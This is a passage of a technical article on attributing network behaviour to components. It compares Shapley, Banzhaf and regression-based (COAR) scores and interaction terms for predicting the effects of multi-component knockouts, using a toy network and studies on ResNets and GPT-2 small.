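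This extends the exact sum from the whole network to any isolated group, but only when the entire group is knocked out. A1 and A2 interact with A3, so their Shapley sum of 4 is wrong even though the sum for all three is right. The researcher also has to know the groups in advance. In the two networks with parts C1 to C4, the Shapley sum for C1 and C2 is right in the network where they form a group and half the true loss in the other. Perfectly isolated groups are unlikely in a transformer because its attention heads read from and write to a shared residual stream.

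### The best linear prediction

Every sum of scores is a linear prediction. Let xᵢ be 1 if part i is intact and 0 if it is out. The predicted outcome is then

b + w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ,

where the w's are the scores and b is an intercept, the predicted outcome with everything out. We can ask which scores have the smallest average squared error over a stated collection of knockouts. Suppose each part stays intact with probability p, independently of the others. Marichal and Mathonet prove that the best score for part i is then its weighted Banzhaf value at p. If p is 1/2, all 2ⁿ sets are equally likely and the best scores are the ordinary Banzhaf values, a result they credit to Hammer and Holzman.

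The proof is short when every part has the same keep-probability p. Because the xᵢ are independent, the best score for each part doesn't depend on the others, and it equals the covariance of the outcome with xᵢ divided by the variance of xᵢ. The variance is p(1 − p), and the covariance is p(1 − p)(E₁ − E₀), where E₁ and E₀ are the average outcomes with part i intact and with it knocked out. The score is therefore E₁ − E₀, which is the slope of the expected outcome F.

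For the six-part network at p = 1/2, the Banzhaf values sum to 6.5, and the intercept is the average outcome minus half that sum, or 5.25 − 3.25 = 2. The fit predicts 8.5 for the intact network, where the actual outcome is 8, and 2 for the network with all six parts knocked out, where the actual outcome is 0. Its average squared error over all 64 sets is 3.25, the smallest possible for a linear prediction.

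Shapley values solve the constrained problem that Faigle and Grabisch describe, in which the scores must add up to v(N) and each set's squared error has its own weight. The weight of a set with s intact parts is

1 / C(n − 2, s − 1),

where C(n − 2, s − 1) is the number of ways to choose s − 1 things from n − 2. (Faigle and Grabisch print the binomial without taking its reciprocal, apparently a mistake.) With six parts, the weights for sets of one to five intact parts are 1, 1/4, 1/6, 1/4 and 1. The fit therefore matches the empty and the full network exactly, and tries hardest on sets that are one part away from either. Over all 64 sets with equal weight, the average squared error of the Shapley fit is 5, compared with 3.25 for the Banzhaf fit. The requirement that the scores add up to the right total makes the predictions worse for random knockouts of half the network.

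### How much a sum can explain

Even the best linear prediction may be a poor one. Explained variance, usually written R², measures how good it is on a scale from 0 (no better than always predicting the average outcome) to 1 (exact). For the best linear fit, the formula of Marichal and Mathonet gives

R² = p(1 − p) × (w₁² + w₂² + … + wₙ²) / Var(v),

where Var(v) is the variance of the outcome over the random knockouts. The six-part network has three groups that don't interact with one another, so we can work out each one's share separately.

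| Parts | Variance at p = 0.5 | Explained | Variance at p = 0.9 | Explained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A1, A2, A3 | 3.94 | 1.69 | 0.036 | 0.001 |
| B1, B2 | 3.00 | 2.00 | 2.462 | 2.333 |
| H | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.360 | 0.360 |
| All six | 7.94 | 4.69 | 2.858 | 2.694 |

R² is about 0.59 (4.69/7.94) at p = 0.5 and about 0.94 (2.694/2.858) at p = 0.9. H has the same effect in every context, so the fit explains all of its variance.

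The fit at p = 0.9 has a higher R² because all three A parts are out in only one draw in a thousand, so its error on them hardly counts, not because it handles redundancy better. It explains less than 3 percent of the variance from the A parts. Each A part scores 0.06, so the predicted loss from knocking out all three is 0.18, while the true loss is 6. Someone looking for a cut set is interested in exactly these rare combinations, which have little effect on R².

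The fit at p = 0.9 also goes wrong on the B pair. Each B part scores 3.6, so the predicted loss of both is 7.2 instead of 4. In a later paper on influence, Marichal and Mathonet derive a formula for the average joint effect of a set. For two parts it reduces to

wᵢ + wⱼ − (2p − 1) × I,

where I is the extra outcome from having both parts beyond their separate contributions, averaged over contexts. For the B parts I is 4, and the correction of 0.8 × 4 = 3.2 brings 7.2 down to 4. The correction is 0 at p = 1/2, which is why Banzhaf sums are right on average for pairs. At p = 0.9, exactly one B part is out in 18 percent of draws and both are out in only 1 percent, so the fit gives up accuracy on the pair to get the single losses nearly right.

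### Fitting scores to random knockouts

In a real model nobody can average over all sets, so the scores have to come from a sample. Shah and colleagues estimate them with a method called COAR, short for component attribution via regression, which works on one test example at a time:

1. Choose the share of the parts to knock out. They used 10 percent for a small image classifier, ResNet-18, and 5 percent for the larger ResNet-50 and a vision transformer.
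2. Draw a random set containing exactly that share of the parts, set its weights to zero, and record the logit margin on the example. Repeat this 50,000 times for the ResNet-18, 100,000 times for the ResNet-50 and 200,000 times for the transformer.
3. Find the intercept and scores that minimize the total squared difference between the recorded margins and the linear prediction.
4. To predict a new knockout, add the intercept to the scores of the parts that stay intact.

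They then drew new random sets, ran the network with each set removed, and computed the correlation between predicted and actual margins for each test image. With 5 percent of the ResNet-50's filters removed, the average correlation was 0.65 for COAR and 0.34 for single-lesion scores, which did better than the three gradient-based alternatives. Squaring these correlations suggests that COAR explains roughly 42 percent of the variation in a typical image's margin, and single-lesion scores roughly 12 percent.

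Part of this advantage follows from the theorem. The regression finds the best linear scores for the same kind of random knockout that the test uses, so with enough runs no other linear scores could beat it. The size of the gap still shows that a filter's effect in the intact ResNet-50 is a poor guide to its effect when 5 percent of the others are missing. The comparison didn't include Shapley or Banzhaf values, so it doesn't rank the regression against them.

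The 0.65 also reflects two kinds of error. Some of the shortfall comes from interactions, which no linear score can capture. The rest comes from sampling, since 100,000 runs give only about 4.4 runs for each of the 22,721 unknowns in the regression (one score per filter, plus the intercept). More runs would reduce only the sampling error.

Besides image classifiers, Shah and colleagues applied the method to two language models, GPT-2 on simple stories and Phi-2 on questions about short passages. They report that the scores predict the effects of knockouts there too.

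### What sets of one size can't determine

Every set in a COAR regression has the same number of parts knocked out, so the regression can determine the differences between scores but not their common level. If each set has exactly k intact parts, adding any constant c to every score and subtracting kc from the intercept leaves every prediction unchanged.

In the six-part network, suppose the experimenter runs only the 20 sets with three intact parts. One best fit gives each A part a score of 1, each B part a score of 2 and H a score of −2, with an intercept of 3. Scores of 4, 5 and 1 with an intercept of −6 give identical predictions for all 20 sets. H looks harmful in the first fit and helpful in the second, and the data can't distinguish them. Regression software will still return one answer, but which one depends on the software's conventions.

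COAR scores therefore approximate weighted Banzhaf values only up to a shared constant. The constant doesn't affect the correlations above, because the test also compares sets of one size, and it doesn't change the ranking of parts on a single image. It does matter when someone uses a score's sign to decide whether a part is harmful, or uses the scores to compare knocking out a few parts with knocking out many. Drawing sets of several sizes fixes the problem. The simplest way is to decide each part's state by an independent coin flip, which also makes the theorem apply exactly.

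### When the test differs from the fit

Shah and colleagues also tested the scores with more parts knocked out than in the regression. On CIFAR-10, a dataset of small photographs, they fitted the ResNet-18's scores with 10 percent of the filters knocked out. The correlation was 0.74 when 10 percent were knocked out at test time, 0.70 at 12.5 percent and 0.68 at 15 percent.

The loss is small, as expected for a small change in p. Marichal and Mathonet give an exact formula for converting scores at one keep-probability into scores at another. Moving from p to p′ changes a part's score by (p′ − p) times the sum of its pairwise interactions, plus terms in higher powers of p′ − p for larger groups. When p falls from 0.9 to 0.85, B1's score falls from 3.6 to 3.4, and A1's rises only from 0.06 to 0.135.

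Larger changes matter more. The table gives the correlation between the summed scores and the actual outcome in the six-part network when each part independently stays intact with the stated probability.

| Scores | Parts intact with probability 0.5 | Parts intact with probability 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| Single-lesion effect | 0.59 | 0.97 |
| Leave-one-in effect | 0.52 | 0.09 |
| Shapley value | 0.76 | 0.68 |
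| Banzhaf value | 0.77 | 0.77 |
| Weighted Banzhaf value at 0.9 | 0.61 | 0.97 |

Scores computed with the wrong keep-probability, whether too high or too low, can be much less accurate. Weighted Banzhaf values at 0.9 are the best possible scores for predicting the effect of knocking out a few components, but they are hardly better than single-lesion effects when many are knocked out.

Single-lesion effects predict almost perfectly at a keep-probability of 0.9 here, but they predicted badly on the ResNet-50 with 95 percent of its filters intact. The number of missing parts probably explains much of the difference. At a keep-probability of 0.9, a network with six parts loses at most one of them in 89 percent of draws, and the single-lesion effects predict those draws exactly. Knocking out 5 percent of the ResNet-50's filters always removes 1,136 of them. A large network can therefore be far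 from its intact state even when the keep-probability is close to 1.

A high correlation can also hide errors in the size of the predicted losses. If every predicted loss were half the true loss, the correlation would still be 1. An engineer who needs the size of the loss, and not just a ranking of sets, should compare the predicted and actual losses directly.

### Interaction terms as predictors

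Instead of choosing better scores for single parts, we can add terms for the way parts interact. Let L(D) be the loss from knocking out the set D in the intact network. The interaction of two parts is

I(i, j) = L({i, j}) − L({i}) − L({j}),

the joint loss minus the two separate losses. A three-way interaction is whatever remains of a joint loss after we subtract the three single losses and the three pairwise interactions, and larger groups follow the same pattern. Gong and colleagues use the resulting identity, in which the joint loss of D is exactly the sum of the single losses and all the interactions within D. Vaidvanathan, Arbour and colleagues (2026), in *The Curse of Multiple Mediators*, prove the same for activation patching.

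The B parts have an interaction of 4 − 8 = −4, and adding this to their single-lesion sum gives the right loss. The A parts have no pairwise interactions in the intact network, because removing any two of them doesn't increase the loss. They do have a three-way interaction of 6, so a researcher who measured every single and pairwise knockout would still predict a loss of 0 for removing all three.

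Pairwise terms predict better when we fit them to random knockouts, because the average then includes cases where A3 is already out and removing both A1 and A2 has an effect. For the six-part network, adding the best pairwise terms raises R² from 0.59 to 0.93 at p = 0.5, and from 0.94 to 0.99 at p = 0.9. In the three-part majority network, however, pairwise terms add nothing at p = 0.5, because the average interaction of each pair is 0, as Marichal and Mathonet calculate. Linear scores explain 75 percent of the variance, and the three-way interaction explains the rest.

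The number of interactions to measure rises quickly with their order. A model with 234 heads and MLP blocks has 27,261 pairs and about 2.1 million triples, and the ResNet-50 has about 258 million pairs of filters. If one set K of missing parts is fixed in advance, the interactions don't have to be measured one by one. Gong and colleagues prove that knocking out K changes another part's knockout effect by the sum of all the interactions, of every order, between that part and members of K. With A1 and A2 out, for example, A3's effect grows by 6, which is the three-way interaction. For GPT-2 small's three primary name-mover heads, measuring every pair they form with the 141 other heads would take 423 joint knockouts and would miss the higher-order interactions. Knocking out each of the other heads in turn with the primaries already out takes 142 runs, including the reference run, and covers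 each head's interactions of every order with the primaries.

When K is not fixed, the researcher has to guess which interactions matter. Butler, Agarwal and colleagues (2025), in *ProxySPEX*, assume that interactions are hierarchical, so a strong interaction among several parts comes with strong ones among its subsets. They draw random sets, run the model on each, and fit many small decision trees, each correcting the errors of those before it. They convert the trees into a list of interactions and keep the strongest. About 200 terms were enough in their tests on sentiment and image captions. SPEX, an earlier method from some of the same researchers, needed about 20,000 runs to find interactions among up to five of 100 inputs. ProxySPEX needs about a tenth as many runs for equally accurate predictions.

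The A parts have this hierarchy at p = 0.5, where single parts, pairs and the triple all contribute. The majority network lacks this hierarchy because its pairs contribute nothing. Butler and colleagues acknowledge that the trees do worse on functions without it.

Their clearest results are for a model's inputs (words or image patches) rather than its parts. On random sets of inputs, ProxySPEX predicted the model's output about 15 to 25 percent better than a linear fit, and its advantage grew with more runs while the linear fit stopped improving. They also note that SHAP, a popular way to estimate Shapley values for inputs, had an R² below 0 in earlier tests, which is worse than predicting the average every time. Shapley values also predicted poorly in the six-part network, though less so, with an R² of 0.37 at p = 0.5, compared with 0.59 for Banzhaf values.

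Butler and colleagues also applied the method to the attention heads of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, taking three layers (96 heads) at a time and measuring accuracy on multiple-choice history questions. Interactions, particularly those between heads in the same layer, accounted for a larger share of the variation in later layers than in early ones. Test accuracy was higher after pruning with ProxySPEX than after pruning with a linear fit or the best of 5,000 random choices. This suggests that interactions between heads are worth modeling, but accuracy after pruning doesn't measure how accurately the method predicts the joint effect of several knockouts.

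### Predicted and actual losses in transformers

Several studies from 2026 measured joint effects that we can compare with the sums of individual effects. For GPT-2 small's primary and backup name-movers, the losses from separate lesions added up to about half the joint loss. Vaidvanathan and colleagues, however, found that the sum greatly overestimated the joint effect in the same model on the same task. They replaced a head's output with its output on a prompt in which no name repeats, and measured the margin between the right and wrong names for 1,000 pairs of prompts.

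| Heads knocked out | Loss of margin |
|---|---|
| The 26 heads known to perform the task | 4.75 |
| The other 118 heads | 1.44 |
| Sum of the two | 6.19 |
| All 144 heads together | 3.68 |

Knocking out every head did less damage than knocking out the 26 heads alone, and this was true for 860 of the 1,000 pairs. The other heads help the model find the right name when the 26 are intact, but they push it toward the wrong name when the 26 are out, so removing them then raises the margin by 1.08. This comparison also gives adding an advantage, because it adds only two numbers, the true joint loss of each group, whereas a sum of single-head scores would add 144.

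Individual heads can also switch between helping and hurting the task when other heads are removed, so no single score for such a head can be right both before and after the removal. Removing one backup head raises the margin by 0.36 in the intact model but lowers it by 0.24 once the primary name-movers are gone. Another head, which favors the wrong name in the intact model, has an effect of −1.25 there and +0.27 without the primary name-movers.

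Vaidvanathan and colleagues found overlap as well as backup between pairs of heads. In 36 pairs, one head detects the repeated name or its position and a later head uses this information. For all 36, the joint effect of knocking out both heads was smaller than the sum of their separate effects. These heads work in series, like B1 and B2.

Wang reports the same kind of overlap for the heads that support copying. In the four models where the five main induction heads matter on their own, the effect of removing them plus the effect of removing the rest of their community is well over the effect of removing the whole community. Sums of single effects are too low for some sets and too high for others, even within one model, so multiplying every prediction by a constant can't correct them.

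Interaction terms also depend on how the experimenter knocks parts out. In Vaidvanathan and colleagues' experiment, three of the four backup heads that behave most like name-movers had almost the same effect whether or not the primary heads were intact, with interactions of at most 0.02. Gong and colleagues, who set the heads' outputs to zero, found substantial repair by the backups. The two studies didn't measure exactly the same thing, but an interaction measured with one kind of knockout shouldn't be used to predict the effects of another.

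Testing on random sets of knockouts can make prediction look easier than it is. In *Through the Looking Glass*, Oskin (2026) counts single neurons and single channels of attention heads as components in a model the size of GPT-2 small. He measures how much each one adds to the raw score of the predicted token in the intact model, and these amounts sum exactly to the components' combined contribution. On average, removing 13 particular components changed the prediction, but removing 13 at random did not. A method can therefore do well on small random sets by always predicting no change, without finding the sets whose removal changes the answer. The exact sum doesn't guarantee correct predictions, because it describes the intact model, and the remaining components compute new values after a knockout.

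A researcher who plans to use predicted losses to choose which parts to remove should test the predictions on sets chosen with them. After a regression on 100,000 random knockouts, running the 50 sets with the largest predicted losses and the 50 with the smallest adds only 100 runs. If the actual losses are far from the predicted ones, the researcher can measure the parts again with the most promising set already removed, or run each candidate set and compare the losses.
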